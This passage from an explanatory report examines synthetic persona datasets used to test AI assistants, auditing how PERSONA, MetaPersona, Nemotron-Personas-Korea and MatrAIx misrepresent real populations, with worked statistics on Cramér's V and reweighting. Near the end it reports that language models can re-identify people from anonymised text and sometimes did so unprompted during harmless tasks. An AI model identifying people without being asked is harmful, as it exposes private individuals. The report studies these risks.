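The drift affected subjects other than elections. As models wrote more of the profiles, the simulated people increasingly chose a $35,000 car with lower emissions over a $25,000 one, liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. These questions had no human answers for comparison, so the results show only that the profiles changed the simulated choices. On 500 other questions that real Americans had answered, no type of profile reliably reproduced public opinion.

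Model-written profiles were also too cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely absent. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* similarly reports average positive sentiment scores of 5.99 for models and 5.60 for real people. This could seriously distort a test involving isolated users. The census fields might contain the right number of older people living alone, but few will be isolated if the model gives most of them a devoted family and a busy social life.

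Models can also infer one invented attribute from another. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers had models write profiles from personality questionnaires. When they set the answers to indicate extreme neuroticism, progressive politics became about 18% more common with one Llama model and 13% with another. The models introduced this link between personality and politics, so a tester who found that an assistant treated anxious users differently might be seeing an effect of their politics.

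### Selecting profiles to match human traits

One remedy is to generate many profiles and keep a set whose answers resemble those of real people. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, started with blog, Twitter and Reddit posts. A model summarized each person's posts as a short profile, and another removed poor summaries, leaving about 160,000 profiles.

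A language model then played each person and completed a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. The researchers compared its answers with those of a million real people from 223 countries and regions. For each profile with answers x, they calculated a weight:

w(x) = density of x among real people / density of x among profiles

A high weight means that a profile's pattern of answers is too rare among the profiles. The researchers kept the 70% of profiles with the highest weights. They then used optimal transport, a method that turns one distribution into another with the least total movement, to favor profiles whose answers were close to human ones. The final set had 5,000 profiles.

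The table compares this set with two others of the same size. The first two columns show the average of several measures of distance from the human distribution. The last column shows the average error in the correlations between traits. Lower is better in every column.

| Profiles | Big Five | Three other questionnaires | Correlations between traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.441 | 1.07 |
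| Random selection from real authors | 0.263 | 0.239 | 0.38 |
| Selected to match human answers | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.37 |

Selection reduced the error by 29% on the questionnaire used for matching, but by only 5% on the others. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o's profiles came from using real people's posts. The joint distribution also remained poor, with an average correlation error of 0.37. An error of that size could mean that two traits with a real correlation of 0.2 have a correlation of 0.57 among the synthetic users.

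The method matches the answers the model gives in each role rather than the traits of the people who wrote the posts. If the model makes everyone seem too calm, the method can compensate by selecting unusually anxious profiles. Composition error would then cancel response error on this questionnaire, but the errors might not cancel in a conversation about medicines.

To represent a particular group, Hu and colleagues retrieve similar profiles and have a model write new ones based on them. This reduced one measure of error from 8.9 to 2.5 for US teenagers, but only from 20.6 to 19.5 for East Asia. The method also brings back details written by a model. One profile of a young liberal, possibly American, became one of a marketing professional and moderate Democrat who volunteers, remains optimistic despite her student debt and owns two rescue dogs.

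Using real posts also creates a disclosure risk that PERSONA's invented values do not. One published profile gives an author's likely sex, approximate age, home city, exercise routine and work schedule. Someone who knows the author might recognize her even though the profile doesn't name her.

### Using relationships from published studies

Another remedy is to look up how attributes are related. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPersona*, used GPT-5.2 to extract variables and relationships from the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of human subjects. To build a population for a particular question, their software works as follows:

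1. It finds about 20 relevant studies and combines their findings into a graph that links demographic attributes to psychological ones, and these to the outcome.
2. It selects a few psychological attributes with the most support in the graph, such as cognitive reflection (the habit of questioning one's first answer) for a study of misinformation.
3. It draws whole records from census microdata, which keeps the demographic combinations intact.
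4. It draws the psychological attributes for each person using a Gaussian copula. This generates correlated random numbers, converts each to a percentile and takes the value at that percentile of the attribute's distribution.

The statistical steps cost almost nothing per person, so creating a population costs less than 50 cents.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on three surveys, giving each synthetic user the demographics of a real respondent. This removed demographic composition error, so any remaining error came from missing attributes or from the model's behavior. They compared MetaPersona against demographics alone, a model-written life story, and psychological attributes that a model chose and filled in. The table gives the distance between the real distribution of answers and the one simulated with GPT-5.2. The surveys use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

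| Outcome | Demographics only | Life story | Model-chosen attributes | MetaPersona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling real headlines from fake ones | 0.248 | 0.303 | 0.257 | 0.118 |
| Support for income redistribution | 0.583 | 0.627 | 0.570 | 0.642 |
| Attitudes to AI tools | 0.808 | 0.863 | 0.871 | 0.616 |

MetaPersona had the lowest distance in six of nine comparisons across these surveys and three models (the others were Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2). On income redistribution, it was the worst of the four methods with two of the models. Ye and colleagues suggest that it helps most when an outcome depends on psychological attributes that demographics do not capture.

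The life stories did worse than demographics alone in six of the nine comparisons. Model-written detail still harmed results with models newer than the ones Li and colleagues used, although less consistently than in the election study.

MetaPersona improved predictions of individual answers less than it improved the overall distribution of answers. In the main test with GPT-5.2, the average error per person fell from 0.257 to 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the distance between the synthetic and real distributions fell by more than half. Many synthetic users therefore still answered quite differently from the people they represented.

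The method also relies on a language model more than its use of published research might suggest. Most abstracts report the direction of a relationship but not its strength, so GPT-5.2 estimates the strength. It also estimates the shape of each attribute's distribution. If a study reports only that isolated people trust doctors less, GPT-5.2's estimates determine how many isolated people in the synthetic population distrust doctors.

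Published findings are least helpful for rare combinations of traits. Abstracts tend to report main effects in large samples, and MetaPersona's graph does not yet represent relationships that differ between groups. If isolation reduces trust in doctors mainly among people who need an interpreter, the graph would apply an average effect to everyone. The synthetic population would then include too few people who need an interpreter and distrust doctors.

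## Nemotron-Personas-Korea: correct totals, wrong combinations

PERSONA and MetaPersona both relied on a language model for some of the relationships between a person's attributes. NVIDIA took more of these relationships from official statistics for Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million invented South Korean adults aged 19 to 99 that it released in April 2026. Outside researchers compared the personas with South Korea's detailed published population tables. They found that the totals for age, sex and province were close, but several combinations involving work were badly wrong.

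Such errors matter because developers already use NVIDIA's personas as test populations. By August 2026, NVIDIA had published sets for ten regions. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) reports that one benchmark of AI memory draws from a pool of 100,000 of these personas. The company APTO used the Japanese set to imitate elderly users in a safety test.

### How NVIDIA built the personas

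Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe four stages:

1. **Draw five personality traits.** Each score comes from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Software converts the score into a short description, such as "very low" openness.
2. **Draw the demographic attributes** from a probabilistic graphical model, a network in which each attribute depends directly on only a few others.
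3. **Have a language model add background**, including skills, ambitions and hobbies.
4. **Have a language model write the descriptions**, which cover topics such as work, travel and food.

Every persona's personality scores are drawn from the same statistical distributions, so personality has no built-in link to age or occupation. The demographic attributes come from official sources, including the national statistics portal, Supreme Court records of names and health insurance data. The Korean internet company NAVER Cloud also contributed data, according to Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026). Auditors cannot check NAVER Cloud's data because they are private. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B wrote the Korean text.

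Meyer and Corneil describe the correlations in these datasets as "statistically faithful". However, *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, NVIDIA's data card for an extended edition of the Korean set, states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation independently. The model leaves out interactions, such as the combined effect of sex and field of study.

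This is a weaker assumption than treating sex and occupation as unrelated. Suppose studying engineering triples a man's odds of working with machinery but makes no difference to a woman's. A model without interactions has to apply one factor to both sexes, so it will put too many women who studied engineering in those jobs and too few men who did. It can still match the official tables of sex by occupation and field of study by occupation, so the missing interaction alone can't explain a mismatch with either table.

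Greco and colleagues write that the model for the US personas encodes "selected joint distributions", and warn that drawing attributes from specified distributions does not guarantee a match with a real population. Quality checks can distort the mix further if they reject rare or dialect-specific records.

### Measuring the strength of a relationship

In June 2026, Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the Korean personas with official sources. The comparison uses Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two attributes are related on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (as strongly related as possible). The formula is

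V = √[χ² / (n × (k − 1))], where χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Here n is the number of people, and k is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. The expected counts are those we would see if the attributes were independent.

In the hypothetical population from the first section, 6 of every 100 people are both older and isolated, while independence would give 2. The other three cells also differ from their expected counts by 4. Therefore

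χ² = 16/2 + 16/18 + 16/8 + 16/72 = 11.1

and V = √(11.1/100) = 0.33. A synthetic version with the same marginals but only 4 older, isolated people per 100 would have a V of 0.17.

Bae divides the synthetic V by the official one and flags the relationship as too weak if the ratio is below 0.7, which is a rule of thumb. The hypothetical synthetic version has a ratio of 0.5, so it would fail. The ratio doesn't show whether the relationships match in direction, because two tables can have equally strong relationships that run in different directions.

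### Which combinations failed

The simple totals were mostly good. The share of each sex was within 0.06 percentage points of the official figure, and the shares of the provinces differed by 0.06 points on average. Age was also close, although the personas included 7.1 points too many people with bachelor's degrees. Bae then checked six combinations:

| Combination | V in the personas | V in the reference | Ratio |
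|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Sex, age and participation in the labor force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

Bae had no suitable official table for military service or names and built a reference from known rates instead, so those two ratios are approximate.

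**Sex and occupation.** The personas make male-dominated jobs look more mixed than they are. Women hold 9.7% of machine operators' jobs in South Korea but 29.3% among the personas. The personas include too few women in office work and in elementary occupations such as cleaning. An average score across machine operators would therefore give women about three times the weight they should have. A separate score for female operators would avoid this problem and would rest on more personas than a representative set would supply.

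The formal verdict depends on how jobs are classified. Bae first used automatic text rules to sort the dataset's 2,120 different job titles into nine official groups, which gave the ratio of 0.58. Bae then reviewed 757 titles by hand and, for example, moved building guards from service jobs to elementary occupations, where the official Korean classification puts them. The reviewed codes raised the ratio to between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the limit.

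| Occupation | Women, official | Women, automatic codes | Women, reviewed codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | 9.7% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Craft workers | 11.1% | 24.9% | 28.6% |
| Managers | 18.8% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| Professionals | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Elementary occupations | 51.4% | 42.7% | 44.4% |
| Office workers | 52.8% | 40.9% | 42.0% |

The shares of women change little between the two sets of codes, so the flattening is more certain than the pass-or-fail verdict. Bae also found that the verdict stayed the same when 20% of the automatic codes were randomly changed. That is weak support, because random coding errors tend to weaken a relationship and would push the ratio further below the limit. The manual review gives more reason to doubt the verdict, although it was done by one person who could see the suggested codes.

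The relationship between field of study and occupation almost disappeared among the personas. In a national survey of university graduates, 83% of those with education degrees worked as professionals, a group that includes teachers, compared with 40% among the personas. Engineering graduates in the survey were about 15 percentage points more likely than arts and humanities graduates to operate plants or machines, while the difference among the personas was one point.

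The survey covered recent graduates in 2018, while the personas include graduates of all ages. But the gap for engineers was just as large when Bae looked only at personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees. The data card says field of study influences occupation, so a relationship this weak goes well beyond the limitation NVIDIA disclosed.

Most South Korean men serve in the armed forces in their late teens or twenties. Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Among the personas, the rate is 1.1% for men aged 19 to 25 and rises to 1.7% for those aged 31 to 35. A developer testing how a mental health assistant responds to conscripts would therefore find hardly any in the dataset, even though it has the right number of young men overall.

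The cause of these failures is unclear. Bae suggests NVIDIA's design choices, default settings in its software or a tendency of the language model toward balanced answers. The last explanation fits poorly with the pipeline that Meyer and Corneil describe, in which the graphical model chooses the occupation before the language model writes anything. Occupation also still varies with sex in the dataset, since the share of women ranges from 25% of craft workers to 59% of service workers.

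### The combinations that passed

The personas' first names fit their ages well. Among personas born before 1950, 14% have one of the old-fashioned names that Bae looked for, compared with 0.25% of those born from 1990 to 2007. The data card lists Supreme Court records of name, birth year and sex among its sources. The graphical model can therefore reproduce a relationship between variables when its inputs include joint data on them.

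Marital status also passed, with no combination of sex and status off by more than 2.9 points. But Bae reports elsewhere in the paper that the overall share of unmarried people is 9.3 points too low, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

Labor force participation passed the ratio test despite large errors. Among men aged 19 to 29, 61% of personas were in the labor force, compared with 45% in official statistics. Among men over 60, the figures were 44% and 58%. The personas' participation varies with age and sex about as strongly as it should, so a tester who looked only at Cramér's V would miss that the set has too few older workers.

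### Results in other countries

Bae also checked the share of women in each type of work in NVIDIA's sets for six other countries. The test flagged a type of work if this share was below 0.8 or above 1.25 times the official share.

| Country | Groups flagged |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 4 of 9 occupations |
| United States | 5 of 10 occupations |
| India | 4 of 8 occupations |
| Singapore | 4 of 7 occupations |
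| Japan | 2 of 7 industries |
| Brazil | 1 of 6 occupations |
| France | 0 of 6 occupations |

The largest error was in the share of women among US construction laborers, which is about 4% in the American Community Survey and about half in the personas.

The table does not rank the datasets by quality, because the number flagged depends on how occupations are grouped and which official source is used. The French set has only eight job titles, which Bae compared in six broad groups, and broad groups can hide errors that cancel out. Merging the South Korean occupations into six groups reduced the number flagged from four to two. Replacing India's labor survey with its 2011 census, which the dataset's documentation cites, increased the number flagged from four to seven.

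### A distance that depends on the official figures

Song and Hong later examined this dependence more closely for sex, age group and province, a combination for which NVIDIA had not documented any independence assumption. Two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces give 204 cells. They measured the total variation distance, which limits the error in the share of any group made up of these cells.

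| Official reference | Distance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Population register, April 2026 | 1.81 |
| Population register, January 2025 | 0.75 |
| 2024 census, all residents | 1.42 |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.56 |
| 2025 census, Korean nationals only | 1.39 |

For comparison, a population with the April 2026 marginals but no relationship among the three attributes would be 5.20 points away from the register. A random sample of a million people from the register would be about 0.51 points away. The distance to the closest census is therefore almost as small as random sampling would produce, though this does not prove that NVIDIA used that census.

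The persona set is fixed, so it becomes outdated as the country ages. People aged 70 or over make up 15.2% of the set, which matched the register in January 2025, but by April 2026 the official share had reached 16.3%. In those 15 months the register moved by 1.60 points, more than twice its original distance from the personas. An auditor who used only the 2026 figures might conclude that NVIDIA's method had failed to represent older people, when the data were mainly out of date.

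The sources also count different people. The register includes Koreans who live abroad but excludes foreign residents. The full census includes foreign residents, 1.9 million of whom were aged 19 or over in 2024. Someone testing an assistant that serves everyone in the country should use the full census, particularly if the test concerns users who need an interpreter. The smallest distance in the table leaves those users out, so it would be the wrong one to report.

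Song and Hong convert the distance into a more familiar unit by asking how large a survey would have a margin of error of 1.81 points. For a share of 50% and a confidence level of 95%, the calculation is

1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.0181

n = 0.25 × (1.96/0.0181)² ≈ 2,900

The worst error in any group's share is about as large as the margin of error in a random survey of 2,900 people, or of about 30,000 people when the personas are compared with the closest census. A survey's margin of error shrinks as more people answer, but this error remains even when all million personas are used, because the mix itself is wrong.

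### Raking and poststratification

Weights can correct a wrong mix of synthetic users by making some count more than others. A tester can multiply each user's score by a weight, or draw users with probabilities proportional to their weights.

If the official count for every cell is available, the simplest method is cell poststratification, which weights each record by its cell's official share divided by its synthetic share. Raking needs only the marginal totals. It adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the next, and repeats until they all match.

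Suppose a synthetic file of 1,000 people has the correct total of 100 isolated people, but only 100 people aged 65 or over when there should be 200. Raking first doubles the weight of every older person and reduces the weight of every younger person to 0.89. This raises the isolated total to 111, so the next step multiplies the weights of isolated people by 0.9 and those of everyone else by 1.01. Further rounds make only small changes.

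| Group | Synthetic file | After matching age | After matching isolation | After raking | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, isolated | 20 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 60 |
| 65 or over, not isolated | 80 | 160 | 162 | 164 | 140 |
| Under 65, isolated | 80 | 71 | 64 | 64 | 40 |
| Under 65, not isolated | 820 | 729 | 738 | 736 | 760 |

Raking corrects both totals and brings the number of older, isolated people closer to the truth, but only to 36 instead of 60, because it preserves the odds ratio. In the synthetic file, the odds of being isolated are 2.6 times as high for older people as for younger ones. That ratio stays the same after every raking step, while the official ratio is 8.1.

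Cell poststratification would reach 60 by giving each older, isolated record a weight of 3. Unequal weights make the results less precise because a few records have a large influence. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example it is 1,000²/1,149, or 870 people.

The Korean personas needed much smaller corrections. Raking them to the April 2026 register, with weights from 0.91 to 1.09, reduced the distance from 1.81 to 0.73 points, equivalent to a survey of about 18,000 people. Cell poststratification, with weights from 0.87 to 1.24, removed the distance and lost almost no precision. A developer who only needs the right mix of age, sex and province can therefore easily fix an outdated set by reweighting it.

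### What weights cannot repair

Poststratification worked because each of the 204 cells contained at least 246 personas. Five-year age groups would give 544 cells, one of them empty, and single years of age would give 2,754, with 25 empty. Bae found that some provinces had no men of certain ages between 90 and 97, and that there were too many men aged exactly 99.

Weighting cannot fix an empty cell, because there are no personas in it to weight. The tester can either create new personas for the cell or merge it with a neighboring one, which assumes that people in both would have similar experiences with the assistant. A cell with one record is hardly better, because that persona would have to represent everyone in the group.

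Most tests use far fewer than a million personas, so empty cells are more common in practice. A cell with 246 records in the full set would be missing from about 78% of random samples of 1,000. Cells also get smaller as more attributes are combined. When Bae combined sex, age group, province, education and occupation, 89,215 personas were in cells with fewer than five records. These small cells don't reveal anyone's identity, because the personas are not real people, but they are a poor basis for conclusions about the groups they represent.

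Weights also leave relationships within a cell unchanged. Poststratification by sex, age and province gives every woman in her forties in Seoul the same weight, whether she works in an office or a factory, so it can change the share of women among machine operators only indirectly. Even if every female operator received the lowest weight in the Korean adjustment and every male operator the highest, women would still make up 23% of operators, compared with the official 9.7%.

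A tester could instead correct the combination of sex and occupation by weighting the personas to the official table. The link between field of study and occupation would still need its own table, as would any other relationship that matters to the test. Correcting the largest errors would also require very large weights. For example, raising the share of young men on active duty from about 1% to 26% would make each of those personas count more than 20 times. Those personas might also represent career soldiers rather than conscripts, since the rate of active duty is nearly constant across ages.

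Weights also don't change how a model behaves when it plays a persona. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had two language models each answer questions about digital services as roughly 8,000 of these personas. After weighting by sex and age, the results still differed from a national survey by 14 to 19 percentage points on average. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked 640 personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, about public policy. The average gap from national surveys was about 30 points with their main model, and reweighting hardly changed it. Some of these gaps could come from attributes the weights did not cover, such as occupation, and the rest from models answering differently from the people they were supposed to represent.

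## MatrAIx: a large test population from a dependency graph and real profiles

NVIDIA's Korean personas got combinations of a few attributes wrong, such as sex and occupation. MatrAIx, released in August 2026, gives each synthetic user up to 1,290 attributes, so many more combinations can be wrong. Researchers led by Xiaomin Li of Harvard and Yuexing Hao of MIT built it to test chatbots, websites and apps before real people use them. The project's home page, *Simulate Before Reality*, advertises 8.3 billion "persona agents", about one for every person on Earth.

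Nearly all of these records are synthetic. The team generated about ten billion from a statistical model, then removed duplicates and surplus records. *MatrAIx* reports a final collection of about 8.4 billion records, of which only 2.2 million came from human sources. The size of the collection doesn't show its quality, because a model can produce any number of records and its errors carry over to all of them.

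The full collection is available only on request. The public set has just under a million records:

| Source | Records | How the team obtained the attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 | A language model read each biography |
| Stack Overflow's survey of software developers | 113,120 | Fixed rules converted the survey answers |
| Amazon review histories | 97,915 | A language model read each person's reviews |
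| General Social Survey (United States) | 63,532 | Fixed rules converted the survey answers |
| PRISM, the set of conversations that PERSONA also used | 1,487 | Fixed rules and a language model |
| Volunteers | 355 | People filled in a questionnaire |
| Statistical model | 400,000 | Software drew them at random |

More than half of the 599,847 human-based records describe people notable enough for a Wikipedia biography, and almost a fifth describe people who answered a survey for software developers. The General Social Survey represents ordinary Americans much better, but the team used only 18 of its variables and left the other attributes blank.

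A tester chooses a group of users and a task in one of four environments: questionnaires, chatbots, websites, and apps on a computer or phone. The library has 1,010 tasks, but 956 come from templates and only 18 involve a website or an app.

### Drawing a person from the graph

The statistical model is a directed acyclic graph, a network in which arrows run from each attribute to those that depend on it and never form a loop. The software follows the arrows. To decide how well someone speaks English, for example, it works as follows:

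1. It draws a region, such as North America.
2. It draws a primary language given the region, such as English.
3. It draws English proficiency given both, after excluding any impossible value.

The third step is difficult because one source may report proficiency by language and another by region, while none reports it for each combination of the two. The software therefore starts with the share of all people at each level of proficiency and multiplies it by one ratio for each source:

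weight = overall share × (share among English speakers / overall share) × (share among North Americans / overall share)

The numbers in this table are an illustration from *MatrAIx*, not the values the system uses.

| English proficiency | Everyone | Primary language is English | Lives in North America | Weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 10% | 0 (excluded) | 0% |
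| Basic | 30% | 8% | 20% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Fluent | 25% | 30% | 35% | 0.42 | 22% |
| Native | 15% | 60% | 35% | 1.40 | 75% |

A rule excludes "none" because a person whose primary language is English must speak some English. Dividing the remaining weights by their total, 1.87, gives the final probabilities. An English speaker in North America with only basic English is unusual but possible, so the software can still produce one.

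### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if region and language are unrelated among people with the same proficiency. Otherwise, the two ratios partly reflect the same fact, and the formula counts it twice.

In the hypothetical population from the first section, 10% of people are isolated, including 30% of those aged 65 or over. Suppose that half of the people who live alone are isolated, whatever their age, so the correct figure for older people who live alone is 50%. The formula gives isolation a weight of 0.1 × (0.3/0.1) × (0.5/0.1) = 1.5, and its absence a weight of 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) × (0.5/0.9) = 0.39, so it would make 79% of older people who live alone isolated. This method can therefore make such a group too large, whereas independent draws made the group of isolated older people too small.

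The team can weaken a ratio by raising it to a power below 1. In this example, a power of zero for age would give exactly 50%. But knowing to choose zero would require data on the combination of age, living alone and isolation, and the software could then use those data directly. The paper does not list the powers the team chose.

### How much of the graph rests on data

The graph has 6,999 arrows. To choose them, the team first looked for datasets that report one attribute broken down by another, and recorded the table behind each arrow. It then checked that each arrow made sense. Finally, a language model suggested pairs that people might have missed, and team members accepted or rejected each one. *MatrAIx* does not report how many arrows came from the language model, or whether those also needed a supporting table, so the share of the graph that rests on data is unknown.

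Some parts are certainly design choices. The team wrote the rules about impossible combinations and added 18 hidden factors, such as financial security and digital engagement, that each make a group of attributes vary together. No survey measures these factors directly, so the team had to decide how strongly each one affects a person's other attributes. The software draws each factor before anything else, which makes financial security and digital engagement unrelated in the synthetic population, although in reality people with little money often have less access to digital services.

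An arrow with a good source can still be wrong for many of the users. The main sources for time use and spending cover the United States and other countries, most of them rich, while the population is meant to represent the world. The links in MetaPersona, by Ye and colleagues, also rest only partly on data, because a language model estimated the strength of most of them.

### Calibration and coherence checks

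The team chose the 400,000 synthetic records in the public set to compensate for the unusual mix of human-based ones. It aimed to match world statistics for age, region, gender identity, and urban or rural residence. For each group, it calculated

synthetic records needed = target share × total records − human-based records already in the group

Suppose 210,000 of the 600,000 human-based records come from North America and the target is 5%. The full million should include 50,000 North Americans, so the formula gives −160,000. Adding synthetic records cannot remove the excess. The team leaves such mismatches in place and publishes a list of them.

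This method can also distort comparisons between groups. If most North Americans in the set come from human sources and most South Asians from the graph, a test that compares the two regions also compares two kinds of profile. Profiles from the graph have a value for all 1,290 attributes, while those from human sources have gaps. An assistant might appear to treat South Asians differently only because their profiles are more detailed. A tester can check for this by comparing regions within one kind of profile.

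*MatrAIx* describes the result as a "best-effort match" to the four marginal distributions but does not compare any combination of attributes with official data. The Korean personas showed that correct totals are only weak evidence that combinations are correct.

The main coherence check applied 21 rules about contradictions and removed 239,310 of the ten billion records, or about one in 42,000. The rate is probably low because the sampling already excludes many impossible values. Like PERSONA's contradiction check, this one cannot detect combinations that are possible but too common.

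Six people rated 100 of the records that a language model had extracted from text, to check whether the source supported them. The average rating across five criteria was 4.1 out of 5. The lowest average, 3.8, was for avoiding claims with no plausible basis. The paper's term "human-grounded" therefore describes where these records came from and does not mean that every attribute is true.

### The same profiles played by three models

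The team ran 18,189 trials on eight tasks, using GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to play the users. Most tasks had about 1,000 users per model, but the two app tasks had only 24 and 20. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Outcome | GPT 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely to schedule an annual checkup in time | 51% | 41% | 30% |
| Hesitates to buy a board game at a new price | 98% | 27% | 83% |
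| Chooses a paid plan for the software Notion | 76% | 23% | 94% |
| Would stop using a chatbot in a test of its honesty | 19% | 15% | 72% |

All three models played the same sample of profiles, so composition error cannot explain these differences. For the paid plan, the highest and lowest shares are about 71 points apart, so at least one model must have a response error of 35 points or more, whatever real people would do. Two companies that each tested prices with only one model could reach opposite conclusions if they used different models.

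Individual users were no more consistent. Across 88 types of answer, two models playing the same person typically agreed no more than they would by chance. This is partly because a model often gave the same answer for almost every user. In the board game task, for instance, every user played by GPT 5.5 or Opus 4.8 wanted a balance of price and quality.

Some models misreported even basic facts from the profile. Haiku 4.5 always gave the correct age group, but GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 did so only 16% and 17% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The paper does not explain this. Models this capable should be able to repeat an age, so a technical fault seems likely. Whatever the cause, matching the ages in the records to official statistics is of little use if the model does not act on them.

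In the chatbot honesty test, users' general level of trust had a statistically significant effect on their answers under all three models, and each model put the four trust groups in the same order. This is encouraging for attributes that bear directly on the task. No other attribute had a significant effect under every model.

### What the adherence test measures

A separate experiment tested adherence, meaning whether a synthetic user's behavior matches its profile. The team chose ten habits, such as using emoji, being polite, telling stories and adding comments to computer code. For each habit in each of the four environments, five users had profiles that called for the habit and five had profiles that called for its opposite, making 400 trials in total.

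Opus 4.8 played all the users and also judged whether they had behaved as instructed. It judged that they had in 366 trials (91.5%). A model that ignored the profiles and always behaved the same way could pass at most half, so the profiles clearly affected how Opus 4.8 behaved. When GPT-5.6-sol played the users and Opus 4.8 still judged, 317 trials (79%) passed. Opus 4.8 may have judged its own behavior leniently, and no human checked the verdicts.

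The score measures how well simulated users follow their profiles, not how closely they resemble real people. A user whose profile calls for emoji passes by filling a short paragraph with them, even if real people who like emoji would use one or two. The test also covers only the extremes of each habit, so a caricature can pass more easily than a realistic person. None of the ten habits concerns age, health, isolation or language, although these matter more in a safety test.

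The failures show which users a model cannot play. In the app environment, none of the five users meant to be impolite were impolite. GPT-5.6-sol failed in all 20 of its attempts to play a long-winded user. A test could therefore lack rude or rambling users even if the population contains the right number of them, and an assistant that handles such people badly would appear to work well.

*MatrAIx* says its results should be used to suggest hypotheses, and that claims about people need validation with people. The team did not measure whether its synthetic users withhold information, object or give up "the way people do", but proposes comparing them with real chat logs.

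The paper also warns against using the same model for the user and the system under test. The model may give higher satisfaction scores to answers in its own style, which would hide problems. The experiments did not measure this effect, so the team recommends repeating important tests with a user model unrelated to the system. The project's public description calls simulation "a tool for exploration, not a replacement for real people". Its home page is more ambitious and describes the next frontier for agents as "learning to behave like us".

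### Removing names from real profiles

Records drawn from the graph pose little privacy risk, because the graph relies mainly on published statistics. The human-based records pose more risk, because each one describes a real person. The team removed direct identifiers, such as names and contact details.

Removing direct identifiers is only the first item on the Census Bureau's list of established protections for microdata. The list also includes grouping extreme values, rounding, setting a minimum population for any area named in the file, swapping data between records and creating synthetic data. MatrAIx uses some similar protections, since its records give age groups instead of exact ages and broad world regions instead of towns. But it also adds a written description to each attribute, which may contain details that the category leaves out.

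The number of attributes creates a larger problem. When the team checked its ten billion synthetic records for duplicates, it compared just 14 of the 1,290 attributes and still found about 9.7 billion different combinations, so very few records matched. Real people's attributes may be less varied, and many human-based records are incomplete, but a detailed record will often fit only one person.

The privacy risk differs by source. The two large surveys add little risk because their answers were already available to researchers and the team only reformatted them. Wikipedia biographies and Amazon reviews are easier to trace because the original text is online. While processing the biographies, the team kept each article's web address and title, which is usually the person's name. According to *MatrAIx*, the de-identified records keep only attributes and descriptions, but the paper also says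 that source information remains attached "where available". It is therefore worth checking the files for such links before sharing them.

### How well language models identify people

Recent experiments show that language models can often identify people from text that doesn't name them. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, and removed the details that directly identified them. A model with web search correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers note that these users were easier to identify than most people because they had not tried to hide.

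Hiding more of the text offers limited protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, so that they could check every identification. The best models identified just under half of the people. Wen and Li then masked names, places and organizations in a sample of interviews whose subjects had been identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. Some models could also name people without searching the web, which is a particular concern for Wikipedia biographies because models are usually trained on Wikipedia.

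Converting text into categories does not remove the risk either. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two of a person's film ratings, with approximate dates and scores, and asked them to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% for an older method designed for the task. Claude 4.5 did no better than the older method. In a separate experiment, models sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked, so a tester could expose someone by accident.

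None of these experiments used MatrAIx records, and the team reports no such test. The success rates could be lower for records with few attributes and higher for well-known people with detailed profiles.

Identifying the subject of a Wikipedia biography could harm them even though the article is already public. The 1,290 attributes include political views, religiosity, chronic illness and anxiety in relationships, and a language model may have inferred some of these from the text. Someone who identified the person could then attribute to them an illness or a political view that the article never mentions and that may be false. The risk is greater for Amazon reviewers, because most of them are not public figures and the team selected people with long review histories.

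### Safeguards and consent

The team took the most care with its 355 volunteers. The questionnaire did not ask for names, contact details or account identifiers, and people could decline any question. Their answers stayed in their browsers until they chose to send them. For all the human sources, extraction was supposed to leave an attribute blank if the text did not support it, which limits how much a model can invent about someone.

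The project also prohibits using the records to impersonate people or build profiles that target them, and expects users not to attempt re-identification. These rules are reasonable but hard to enforce once anyone can download the files. Reconstruction of census records showed that published data can put people at risk even without names. The paper reports no method, such as differential privacy, for limiting what the human-based records could reveal.

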